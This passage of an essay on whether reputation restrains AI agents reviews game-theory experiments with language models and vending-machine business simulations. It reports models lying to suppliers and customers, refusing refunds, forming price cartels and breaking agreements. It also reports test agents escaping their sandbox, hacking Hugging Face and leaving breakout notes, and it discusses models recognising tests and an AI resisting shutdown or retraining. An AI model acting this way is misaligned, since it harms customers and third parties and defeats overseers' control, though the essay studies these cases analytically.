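The most capable models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6, met only scripted opponents, such as tit for tat, and played each game once against each script. Scripts don't cheat early in anticipation of the other side cheating, so the experiment could not show the slow unravelling that Embrey and colleagues saw among students. Small samples are a lesser worry for the Gemini result. The models played between 56 and 616 cooperation games each, and even 56 games without one honest final round would make a true rate of honest final rounds above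 about 5 percent unlikely. Some of Affonso's totals do not agree. The two sets of trials described in the paper should add up to about 57,900, but the reported total is 51,906.

Cooperation rates also changed greatly from one version to the next. Among OpenAI's small models, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3 percent of the time and GPT-5 Nano only 1.5 percent. Among Google's Flash models, the rate rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3. All the models faced the same incentives, so the prospect of further rounds cannot explain the differences. Affonso attributes them to how each developer trains its models, which is plausible, but the study did not vary the training.

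### Players who never heard about the end

A model can respond to the end of a game only if it is told when the game will end. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) correct an error on this point in an earlier release of their paper. They had run a repeated prisoner's dilemma among seven models and compared the results with constant cheating, the predicted behavior when everyone knows when the game will end. On rereading the transcripts, they found that every game had lasted 15 rounds but no prompt had mentioned this, so the prediction did not apply.

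The researchers found a second error in the same data. They had capped the length of each answer, and some models used up the allowance on hidden reasoning and returned nothing. The program recorded each empty answer as cheating, and these made up 78 percent of Kimi K2's moves. Cooperation therefore seemed to fall to 76 percent as the games went on, but among genuine answers it stayed between 89 and 95 percent through round 15.

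Other papers may contain similar mistakes that nobody has corrected. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, report that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large drifted towards cheating near the end of ten-round games whose length they knew. That would fit the theory. But the paper's text treats Option A as cheating, while its main payoff table implies that Option B is, because B gives the higher payoff whatever the other player does. This is probably a slip in the writing, but the result depends on which option means cheating, so it deserves little weight until somebody has checked the code.

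### A chance of another round

Most trading relationships have no announced last day, so a better test of the theory is to vary how likely the players are to meet again. Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, did this with six models, copying an earlier experiment on people by Dal Bó. In each game, the players knew either the number of rounds or only the chance that another round would follow. The researchers matched the two kinds of game by expected length, so a 75 percent chance of continuing corresponds to four rounds.

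| What the players knew | People cooperated | Models cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 round | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Exactly 2 rounds | 10.1% | 21.4% |
| Exactly 4 rounds | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| No chance of another round | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| 50% chance of another round | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| 75% chance of another round | 37.6% | 37.8% |

In this game, two honest players got 65 points each, two cheats got 35 each, and a player who cheated an honest partner got 100. The critical discount factor, the lowest chance of another round at which self-interested players can sustain cooperation, is therefore (100 − 65)/(100 − 35), or about 0.54. A 50 percent chance is just below this threshold and a 75 percent chance is well above it. People cooperated more as the chance rose, but the models' average cooperation hardly changed between 50 and 75 percent.

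The first and fourth rows describe the same game, a single round with nothing after it. People treated the two alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt mentioned a zero chance of another round than when it mentioned no chance at all. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cooperation rate rose from 37.5 to 100 percent. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models respond to the mention of a future and not to how likely it is. The averages also include two models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, that almost always cheated. Even with a 75 percent chance of another round, they cooperated in only 4.3 and 0.8 percent of rounds, although mutual trust would have left both better off.

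Some small models do not react even to the mention of a future. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Four players each received 20 tokens a round and could put any of them into a common pot. Every token in the pot paid each player 0.4 tokens, so everyone gains if all contribute, but each does better by keeping his own tokens. People's contributions to such pots fell by about 0.9 tokens a round over ten rounds, while the models' contributions stayed level or rose.

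Only the instruction-trained version of the largest model gave more when the game had no fixed end, by 1.8 to 3.3 tokens. It did not cut its contribution in the last round, even when the prompt pointed out that this was the last. Teo suggests that the models recall a typical response to a type of game rather than work out what their place in this game implies. Affonso's newer and larger models did react to the last round. The two studies would be consistent if only more capable models reason backwards from the end, but neither tests this directly.

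Some models may also be able to sustain cooperation but not do so unprompted. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that anyone can download, including several reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. These tended to take the immediate gain, which ruined longer cooperation. For several of them, a short reminder to think about the total payoff over all rounds made them repay cooperation and punish cheating more consistently. The game was the same, so the poor results were partly due to the lack of this reminder in the original prompt.

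### News and memory

Most sellers need the good opinion of people they have not yet met. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) built a small society of AI agents in which no pair meets twice. In each meeting one agent, the donor, can give up an amount c to give the other a larger benefit b. The agents then switch roles and partners for the next round.

Helping someone who can never return the favour makes sense only if others hear of it. If they do, and they help only those who have helped, a donor who gives up c now receives b in the next round. With a discount factor δ, helping is worthwhile if δb ≥ c, or δ ≥ c/b. If c is 1 and b is 3, δ must be at least one third.

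The researchers told every agent to pursue its own long-run gain, and compared societies where recipients could post public comments about their donors with societies where they could not. Without comments, none of the four reasoning models ever helped anyone. With comments and no fixed end to the game, they helped in 69 to 100 percent of meetings. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode reached 100 percent, and OpenAI's o4-mini 98. When the game had a known last round, the reasoning models mostly refused to help, even though others could comment on them. They also helped less when the researchers lowered the discount factor.

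This result matches the theory more closely than any other in these experiments. Given the same instructions, the same models were honest when news of their conduct spread and dealings would continue for a long time, and dishonest when either condition was missing. The ordinary chat models followed incentives less closely. GPT-4o Mini, for example, helped 36 percent of the time when there were no comments and it gained nothing by helping.

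Zhu and colleagues tested false gossip by adding two agents that always refused to help, praised each other and slandered everyone else. With most of the models, the honest agents still earned more than these two, because the honest agents compared the comments with their own experience. Cooperation dropped sharply when the researchers replaced the written comments with a 1 or 0 and did not explain which was good.

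Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *The Memory Curse* that AI models cooperated less in most tests when they could see more past rounds, although more information about past conduct might be expected to help. Two or three copies of the same model played one of four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99 percent chance of another round each time. Cooperation fell as the visible record grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1 percent of the time when it could see two past rounds and 20.6 percent when it could see 80.

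With no memory, most models cheated, as the theory predicts. But cooperation also declined when the records were long. Liu and colleagues think that a stray act of cheating provokes retaliation, and that the models keep reacting to both because they stay in the prompt for dozens of rounds. To check, they replaced the real record with an invented, friendly one while keeping the prompts equally long, and much of the cooperation returned. The record's content caused the decline, not its length alone.

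They also trained one small model, Mistral-7B, on examples of long-run reasoning from a single game. After training, its cooperation rate when given an 80-round memory rose by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game, including in games it had not trained on. But 98 percent of the training examples ended in a cooperative choice, so the model may have learned to cooperate more than it learned to think ahead. The researchers acknowledge that they reduced this possibility but did not eliminate it.

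When players make mistakes, a perfect memory keeps every grievance alive. The diamond dealers' secrecy about settled disputes prevented this.

### A vending machine business

Payoff tables leave out most of what a business does, such as haggling with suppliers and handling complaints. Andon Labs, which tests how AI agents run businesses, built a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which a model starts with $500, manages a vending machine for a simulated year, and is scored on its final balance. According to Futurism, the second version added late deliveries and suppliers who go out of business or try to overcharge. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run rival machines.

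Claude Opus 4.6 finished its year with about $8,017, against $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro, according to the business magazine Inc. The magazine quotes Andon Labs' list of the model's behavior, which includes fixing prices, lying to suppliers about exclusivity and lying to customers about refunds. In one case the model offered a customer $3.50 back and then reconsidered. Claude World, an unofficial site, quotes a year-end review in which the model listed "Refund Avoidance" as a successful strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars. The site also describes a supplier that cut its prices by 40 percent because the model claimed to buy more than 500 units a month from it alone. The model had actually bought from competitors, and it placed only one more order with that supplier.

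The theory would predict much of this behavior from an agent with little to lose. The model had only one order left to place, so it had almost no future dealings with the supplier to protect. Refusing refunds is profitable if disappointed customers keep buying, and whether they did depended on how Andon Labs had programmed them. A simulated customer who looks only at price imposes no reputational penalty. The scoring rule also creates a last-round problem. Andon Labs counts only the money, so the agent's reputation is worth nothing on the final day, whereas a retiring owner in Tadelis's model could sell the business's name.

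Later models did not improve steadily. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (May 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, though less often than earlier models, and found none of the earlier models' deceptive behaviour. Opus 4.8 also earned less. Deception may have been profitable, but two models differ in too many ways for one comparison to show this. Claude Fable 5 then returned to the old tactics. According to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, it falsely told a supplier that "a competing distributor" was quoting less, and planned to turn a rival into a dependent customer so that it could dictate the rival's prices.

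The company's next contest put Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the same busy San Francisco street and gave them pseudonyms and email, as Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reported in August. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5 won with a record average of $11,182, partly by inventing bids from suppliers and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also broke 11 agreements with its rivals, far more than the other models, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. A diamond dealer with that record would have had nobody left to trade with, but Opus 5's rivals did not punish it enough to make breaking its promises unprofitable.

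### When agents keep faith with each other

The agreements that Opus 5 broke were agreements to charge customers more. An agent that secretly undercuts a cartel betrays the other sellers but unintentionally helps buyers. An agent that keeps such promises is more worrying for buyers. In other business simulations that Andon Labs ran, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. In the Arena, against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to propose one.

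Economists worried about pricing software before language models could run a shop. In a 2020 study, Emilio Calvano and co-authors let simple programs set prices against each other in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much profit each action brings in each situation and adjusts it after every try. Nobody told the programs to cooperate and they could not send messages, but they learned to charge more than competing sellers would. When a rival cut its price, they cut theirs too, then gradually returned to the high price. The threat of such retaliation also holds human cartels together.

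The high price depends on repeated dealing, as it did for the two rival shops, and the speed of software probably makes it easier to sustain. Suppose that undercutting a rival earns a shop an extra $100 a day until the rival notices, and that the price war that follows costs the shop $1,500. If the rival reviews prices once a month, undercutting gains about $3,000, which is more than the price war costs. If the rival's software checks every hour, undercutting gains about $4, so the shop does better to keep its price high, and customers pay more.

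Language models can reach the same outcome more directly, by messaging each other to agree on a price. Unlike Calvano's programs, they leave written evidence, which may help the authorities because competition law mainly forbids agreements. The messages would also show who proposed what, which makes the agreements easier to break up. An agent that knew this might prefer to collude without writing anything down.

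### What the models know about the test

The models in these experiments pursued points or money because a prompt told them to, not because they gained anything from them, so the results partly measure how literally a model follows an instruction to win. Small changes in wording can also change how a model behaves. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the rules of a bluffing game in three ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed about 59 percent of the time under all three, while GPT-4o-mini went from 8 percent to more than 65 percent when they removed the story and left only the rules. Huynh and colleagues ran their games in English and Vietnamese and found that the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

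A model may also recognise a test. The models in the Opus 5 contest knew that they were in a simulation, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation*. A model that knows its customers are imaginary may treat lying to them as part of the game, and behave better with real ones. Or it may behave better in a test because it expects its developer to read the transcript. List's card dealers were likewise kinder in the laboratory than in the market. These results do not show whether the models behave better or worse in tests than they would with real customers.

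The findings also go out of date quickly. The newest models in Affonso's comparison, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, already had successors by August 2026, when Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were selling snacks in a simulation. GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano differed so much that nobody can safely assume a new model will treat its partners as the last one did.

Real customers would make a better test, because they remember how a seller treated them and can take their money elsewhere. By August 2025, Andon Labs had put seven real vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms (*Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers could message them on Slack. An agent that refused a refund would meet the same people the next day. Comparing its refunds with those of the same model in the simulation would show whether having to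 face customers again makes it more honest.

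## Could an AI system have a reputation to lose?

It is hard to say what an AI system's reputation belongs to, because an operator can switch to another model overnight and keep the shop's name. A firm could not replace its whole staff that quickly. If an office worker could not get a refund from a vending-machine agent and the operator then switched models, she would hold a grudge the next day against a system that had never dealt with her.

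### What carries the record

A popular model runs as many copies at once, each handling its own conversation or task. The copies share weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model responds, so if one copy lies to a supplier, another in the same position will probably lie too. One lie therefore tells the supplier more about the other copies than one dishonest salesman would tell it about a firm. But that gives the copy that lied no extra reason to be honest, because it completes its own task while the other copies lose most of the trust. Other German carmakers similarly lost sales over Volkswagen's cheating.

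This would change if the copies pursued a common goal, since each would then count the others' losses as its own. Such copies might guard their shared name better than a firm's staff do, because employees also have their own careers to think about. There is some evidence that copies may try to help each other. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. One agent left notes on its attack for future versions, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). The notes reportedly covered how agents could break out of contained environments, so they don't show that copies would try to keep anyone's trust.

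A model's past behavior is also a weaker guide than a firm's, because updates can change a model faster than a firm's habits usually change. In Affonso's games, one of OpenAI's small models cooperated half the time and a later one almost never did, so a customer who trusts a developer's new model because the old one behaved well may be badly wrong.

An agent may also act under somebody else's name. If it answers email from a user's account, recipients will blame the user for its lies. Employees also act in their firm's name, and the firm can dismiss those who embarrass it. A user can dismiss an agent even more easily, but the next person to use a copy of the same model will not know why the agent was dismissed.

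Identifiers for agents could fix this. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving one to each instance of an AI system, such as a particular chat session, so that anyone about to deal with that instance can look up information about it. Similarly, an identifier for a particular Boeing 747 also leads to information about other 747s. A complaint about one instance could then count against the whole model. The proposal fits best where a system can do a lot of damage, for example by making payments or contacting real people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that would link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it.

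Someone would have to require AI agents to carry identifiers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that businesses which deal only with agents could demand one before each transaction. A business that also serves people would find this harder, because an agent without an identifier could pose as a person. Attackers could also steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) described such schemes as being at an early stage and said it was not yet possible to tell whether they would work at scale.

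### Ratings that cost less than a cent

One large public system of this kind is ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains, public ledgers that no single company controls. Since January 2026 anyone has been able to register an agent, and anyone except the agent's own controllers can rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May.

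| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a live service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated fakes | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of tampering with a reputation | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

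Of about 173,000 registered agents, only some 12,000 offered a live service. An owner cannot rate his own agent from his own account, but he can open other accounts and use those. Some flagged reviewers may be honest people whose accounts only looked coordinated, but the scores would be useless as a guide even with a much lower rate of fakes. *AgentValve* (2026), drawing on the same data, notes that more than 98 percent of the ratings include neither a declared proof of payment nor a link to a task. The eBay buyers who paid extra for an established name probably would not have done so if anyone could have forged the record for a few cents.

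Each registered agent is also a token that its owner can sell along with its ratings, like the business names in Tadelis's model. Customers in that model do not see the sale, but customers on a blockchain can, because the transfer is public and the registry clears the agent's payment address when it happens. A careful customer could therefore give the old ratings less weight.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can steal what its customers have entrusted to it and start again under a new name. In the model, a good reputation makes future business more valuable, which is a reason to stay honest, but it also brings in more money to steal.

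Suppose that an agent handles $100,000 of other people's money a month, earns a 2 percent fee, and could steal half of one month's money. Stealing brings in $50,000 instead of $2,000. If the agent then needs a year to win back the same business under a new name, and earns nothing until then, it gives up $24,000 in fees. It still gains $24,000 overall, however patient it is, and can steal again once the new name is established. Patience normally supports honesty because a cheat loses its business for good, but this agent gets its business back after a year.

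Gatta and colleagues examine one remedy, a deposit that grows with the money an agent handles and that the agent loses if it cheats. In the example, a deposit of $24,000 would make stealing no better than honesty. A flat fee for each new name would work less well, since $5,000 is enough to deter an agent that handles $10,000 a month but hardly matters to one that handles $100,000. Deposits also tie up money that honest agents could have used elsewhere, and Gatta and colleagues find that this can make honest work less attractive.

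An ordinary firm finds it harder to disappear than an AI agent does, because a marketplace can ask for its business documents and bank details, and a court can pursue its owners. People who deal with an agent can have the same protection if its registration names a person or company that answers for it, but ERC-8004 does not require that.

Other remedies have been proposed but not put into practice. AgentValve would limit how much money agents place at risk with one another, so that a ring of fake agents could not raise its limit by vouching for its own members. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose separate records for each kind of task that also show how strictly the work was checked. They argue that skill at fixing software is little evidence of skill at security audits, and that agents can learn to satisfy whatever test produces the score. *AgentHub* (2025) proposes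 a registry that would add usage statistics, audits and test results to technical descriptions of agents. ERC-8004 includes a third registry, for independent checks of agents' work, but in May Xiong and colleagues found that it was not running on any of the three blockchains.

### Memory and retirement

A firm keeps files, and its older staff remember who let them down, but a language model retains nothing from one request to the next. Activant Capital's *The Last AI Switching Cost* (2026) explains that an agent must resend its history with every request, and that companies now sell memory as a separate layer of software. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (August 2026) noted that agents in ordinary use increasingly remember earlier work.

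Reputation can restrain an agent that has no memory of its own, as long as its customers remember its conduct and it knows that they will. The reasoning models in Zhu and colleagues' experiment started helping strangers once others could comment on their conduct. But an operator who can wipe an agent's memory can leave it unaware that a customer has reason to distrust it. This makes reputation a weaker restraint on today's agents than on firms, though ordinary software can fix the problem. A longer memory might not help much by itself, since many of the models in Liu and colleagues' experiments cooperated less when they could see more of the past.

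Retirement is harder to fix. Anthropic withdraws old models to free capacity for new ones, and users have to move to a replacement, according to its *Model deprecations*. Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through what Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* calls a full retirement process, which includes interviewing the model about its view of its retirement. A model that knew its retirement date would face a last-round problem, and Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour in the tenth round of Affonso's games shows that some models respond to one.

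Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said these steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

A model that exists only as stored weights, however, sells nothing and has no customers to lose, much like a brand that its owner has stopped using. Anthropic hopes to make old models available again one day, and a model that valued this might see retirement as a pause instead of an end. But that prospect is the same for honest and dishonest models, so it gives a model no reason to behave well. It may still give models less reason to resist retirement, which matters because Anthropic lists safety risks among the downsides of retiring models.

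The shop that an AI agent runs can outlast the model behind the agent, and the next model then serves the same customers. The shop's owner can therefore expect future business, which is what restrains a firm from misconduct, but the outgoing model has only the rest of its task ahead of it.

### Does the agent have anything to lose?

A supplier can punish a firm by withholding goods it needs, which makes the firm's owners poorer. AI agents can now handle money, and Info-Tech Research Group reported that those on Amazon's cloud service can make payments. But the money generally belongs to someone else. When somebody registers an agent under ERC-8004, its earnings initially go to the owner's address. If the agent forfeits a deposit, the person who put it up loses the money.

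Gatta and colleagues' model treats the agent and whoever controls it as a single party that gains from theft and pays the penalty. In practice the two are separate, like a company's managers and its shareholders. But an agent's owner can read its records, rewrite its instructions or replace it within minutes, so a careful owner with money at stake could control an agent more tightly than shareholders control a chief executive.

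An AI agent can have something to lose during a task. In the vending-machine simulation, a supplier's refusal to deal with a lying model would have lowered the model's score, though on the last day the model would have had nothing left to lose. Nobody has shown that today's models have goals that last beyond a task. Without such goals, a model would lose nothing it wanted if partners refused to deal with it afterward.

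An AI system with lasting goals would have more to lose and would more closely resemble Klein and Leffler's firm. Writers on AI safety also worry most about this kind of system. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose letting AI systems own property and make contracts, which would give such a system lawful gains to protect.

### Who did it?

OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack were more complete than the evidence most fraud investigators have about a dishonest manager. According to Forlini (2026), in *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, OpenAI staff reconstructed the attack by searching more than 7 billion logs with the help of AI models. The logs recorded what the agents did step by step, including how they worked together through message boards.

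Outsiders had much less information. The agents broke out between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face described an attack by an "autonomous AI agent" on 16 July, and OpenAI reportedly did not know until then that anything had happened. The two companies made official contact around 20 July, and OpenAI confirmed its agents' role the next day. This was far quicker than the nine years it took most parents to hear about Beech-Nut's juice. But Hugging Face had found a break-in on its own servers, which is easier to notice than a false quotation or a refund that never arrives. By 28 July, OpenAI had found four other services that its agents had breached.

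The records are of little use if nobody reads them. Anthropic found three unrelated cases of similar behaviour by its own models, but only when it searched its records after the Hugging Face breach. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that monitoring such logs "sounds like 101". The developer also decides how much to publish. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that on 24 July executives at other AI firms were demanding more details from OpenAI, which promised a technical report but gave no date. A developer that fears for its reputation has the same reason to stay quiet that Beech-Nut had. In this case, however, many observers praised OpenAI for its candour, which may encourage other developers to disclose incidents.

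An agent identifier would have shortened the search only if the agents had kept it after leaving the test environment, and agents trying to hide would drop it. Identifiers work better as a condition of trade, because a marketplace can turn away an agent without one, while the victim of a break-in has no chance to check beforehand.

### Can customers leave?

Businesses can change AI suppliers more easily than they can change many other suppliers. Among those that use Anthropic or OpenAI, 52 percent pay both, according to Ramp (2026), which manages corporate spending and can see what its customers buy. Its study of Anthropic's customers also found that 43 percent had switched from another AI vendor. Ramp's economist describes the large contracts as "not particularly restrictive", based on accounts from businesses that signed or saw them. Consumers can move from ChatGPT to a rival in seconds,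 according to TechRound, whereas English households cannot change their sewage company when its works leak.

Switching is harder for a company that has built its own software around one model. Frank Nagle, a researcher quoted by MIT Sloan, expects switching from a closed model to an open one to be costly in the short run, even where it saves money later. Activant Capital argues that an agent's stored memory is becoming the last serious obstacle to switching, since a new supplier would start without it. Customers who can switch easily today may find it harder in a few years.

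Many people who deal with an AI agent did not choose it. A traveller who asks an airline for a refund may be talking to a model that the airline selected, and she can avoid it only by flying with someone else. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) reports that customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3 percent of classified business spending on AI in October 2026, up from 0.8 percent in June, and suggests that chatbots may explain the growth. The airline can switch models, but it has no reason to if the model saves money by refusing valid claims.

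Switching suppliers also achieves little if they all have the same fault. A customer who dropped OpenAI because its agents had escaped would find that Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' systems too.

### OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack

The attack harmed Hugging Face as a bystander, just as the electroplating company harmed the fishermen downstream. OpenAI's customers had lost nothing. The evidence from British banks and American polluters suggests that OpenAI would face little market penalty. But one might expect a larger penalty because businesses let OpenAI's agents work inside their own systems, and an agent that escapes from its maker might misbehave there too.

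OpenAI had no publicly traded shares, so nobody could measure an abnormal return directly. The nearest substitute was SoftBank, a Japanese investor with a stake of roughly $65 billion in OpenAI. Quartz (2026) reported that SoftBank's shares fell more than 12 percent in a day in June after a report that OpenAI might delay its stock-market listing. The shares clearly respond to news about OpenAI, so an event study around 16 and 21 July would be possible. The results would be noisy, since SoftBank owns much else and news of the attack emerged over several weeks. Forlini expected OpenAI's handling of the affair to affect the price of its eventual listing, but that is a forecast rather than a measured loss.

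The best evidence on customers is the share of American businesses using Ramp that pay each developer. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI thesis* gives the July figures, and Ramp's later monthly letters give the rest.

| Month in 2026 | Paying OpenAI | Monthly change, points | Paying Anthropic | Monthly change, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | 39.7% | +0.23 | 43.5% | +1.1 |
| August | 39.8% | +0.09 | 43.8% | +0.34 |
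| September | 40.6% | +1.12 | 43.8% | +0.25 |
| October | 40.6% | 0 | 44.8% | +1.1 |

The September changes do not quite match the August levels, presumably because Ramp revised them. OpenAI's growth almost stopped in August, the first full month after the news, but it had already slowed in the months before the attack, and Anthropic's growth slowed in August too. If OpenAI would otherwise have gained the same 0.34 points as Anthropic, it fell short by a quarter of a point, or about 0.6 percent of its business customers. By comparison, BP's petrol stations lost 4.2 percent of their sales in the month after the Deepwater Horizon spill, and Beech-Nut lost a fifth of its apple juice sales after the indictment.

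The loss could be larger than these figures show. They count a business as a customer whether it spends $20 or $20 million, so a large customer could have halved its spending without affecting the table. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, 1 percent of firms account for 80 percent of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Price cuts also make the spending figures hard to interpret. Both developers had announced a series of cuts by the time Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* appeared, and Ramp attributed much of the drop in spending to falling prices and cheaper models. OpenAI's own revenue would be a better measure, but press reports of it rely on unnamed sources, and even a reliable figure would not show what the company would have earned without the attack.

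Other companies responded without withdrawing their business. Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that dozens of them, led by Nvidia, formed an alliance to build open-source tools for cyber defence. Many also signed a letter urging the US government not to ban AI models whose weights anyone can download. Microsoft signed it, and OpenAI did later. Delangue asked OpenAI for the details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, which resembles a claim for damages more than a refusal to deal.

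Most of the identifiable costs are ones that OpenAI chose to bear. Its investigation used 3 million hours of processor time, worth between $4 million and $15 million by the estimates Forlini collected, though the company may have taken this from its existing research budget. It also paused some AI training for two weeks (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). A firm might do all this to protect its reputation, to avoid a second attack or to satisfy officials, so its motive can't be inferred from the costs.

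Official action should be counted separately from reputational loss, because a fine or damages would be a legal penalty even if no customer left. Hacking another company is a felony when a person does it, but Forlini explains that the law has not yet settled whether OpenAI's agents count as entities in their own right or as an extension of the company. If a court treated an agent as a separate entity, it would have to find a penalty for a defendant that owns nothing.

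The public had no such doubt about whom to blame. Delangue took his demands to OpenAI's executives, and Forlini said the question for investors was whether they could trust OpenAI. The reputation at stake was OpenAI's, and losing it could affect the agents only through what OpenAI did to them afterwards. OpenAI can retrain a model or shut it down, which is more than any firm can do to its staff. But it did not know for several days that its agents had left the test environment, and its reputation could not have restrained them during that time.

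## Would trade restrain an AI able to take what it wants?

OpenAI could still shut down the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A more capable AI might be able to stop its makers from shutting it down, and it would then have less reason to care what they thought of it. It might still behave well if it needed to trade with people. But the firm in Klein and Leffler's model has to please its customers because a government stops it from taking their money. Trade would restrain an AI that no one could stop only if the AI preferred trading with people to robbing them.

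Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that trade could restrain such an AI for a long time if the law let it own property and make contracts. They base this on a few small game-theory models, and the result depends on each model's assumptions.

### Why each side would attack

The AI in their argument has goals that people do not share, and it can plan around others' decisions. It has moderate power, meaning that it could win a conflict with humanity but could also lose. Current law treats the AI as its developer's property. If its goals overlap with the developer's by 40 percent, the developer would like to replace it with a system whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The AI cannot achieve its goals once it is replaced, so it has a reason to resist. Governments would probably side with the developer.

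Under Salib and Goldstein's broad definition of an attack, people attack the AI if they shut it down, retrain it or take total control of it, and the AI attacks people if it tries to stop them from pursuing their own goals. Both sides have reason to aim for a permanent victory, because an opponent who recovers will strike back.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
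| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Like the two merchants with their parcels, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when peace would have given them 3,000 each. Salib and Goldstein say that only the order of the payoffs matters. That order depends on the winner gaining the loser's resources, and on striking being better than being struck. They accept that other games might fit the situation, including one in which each side attacks only if it fears the other will. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

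Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, because it already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down would help only sometimes. In the table, people get 5,000 if they exploit an AI that does not fight back. If the law made them give 1,500 of that to the AI, the AI would get more by obeying than the 1,000 it gets by fighting. People would keep 3,500, which is more than the 3,000 they get by leaving it alone. But if people got only 3,999 from exploiting the AI, no split could give the AI at least 1,000 and people at least 3,000. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since every protection for the AI reduces what they get.

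### Small contracts instead of a treaty

The two sides could sign a contract not to attack each other, but no court could enforce it. If the AI broke the contract and won, there would be no working courts left, and perhaps nobody left to bring a case. If people broke it by destroying the AI, the only party with a claim against them would be gone.

However, courts can enforce ordinary deals. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computer time. Salib and Goldstein give such a deal the same payoffs as the merchants' trade if it can't be enforced. If it can, a party that cheats has to pay damages and ends up with 2 instead of 5, so it does better by keeping the deal and earning 3. The AI would also need the right to own property, so that it could keep what it earned, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it.

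Each deal is small, but an attack by either side ends all later deals. In the article's model, a party that trades honestly earns 3 a round, so after 1,667 rounds it has earned more than the 5,000 it would have gained from a surprise attack. Neither side has to believe a promise of peace if it can see that the other has more to gain from continuing to trade.

### How much trade is enough?

The figure of 1,667 leaves out discounting, which can keep the total below 5,000 however many rounds there are, though Salib and Goldstein say it would in general just increase the number needed. At a discount factor of 0.99, receiving 3 every round for ever is worth only 300 today. With one deal a round, the discount factor would have to be above 0.9994 for the total to exceed 5,000. The number and value of the deals in each round therefore matter more than the number of rounds.

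This illustration uses the article's payoffs but not its model. Suppose that peace is worth 3,000 to the AI even without trade, and that a surprise attack would give it 2,000 more. Each deal gives it 3 instead of the 1 it would get without a deal, a gain of 2. A deal repeated every period at a discount factor of 0.99 is therefore worth 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 today. Ten such deals a period would exactly match the gain from attacking, so the AI keeps the peace only if it expects more than ten.

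| Discount factor | Value today of one deal, repeated | Deals a period that match a gain of 2,000 | Deals a period that match a gain of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.99 | 200 | 10 | 100 |
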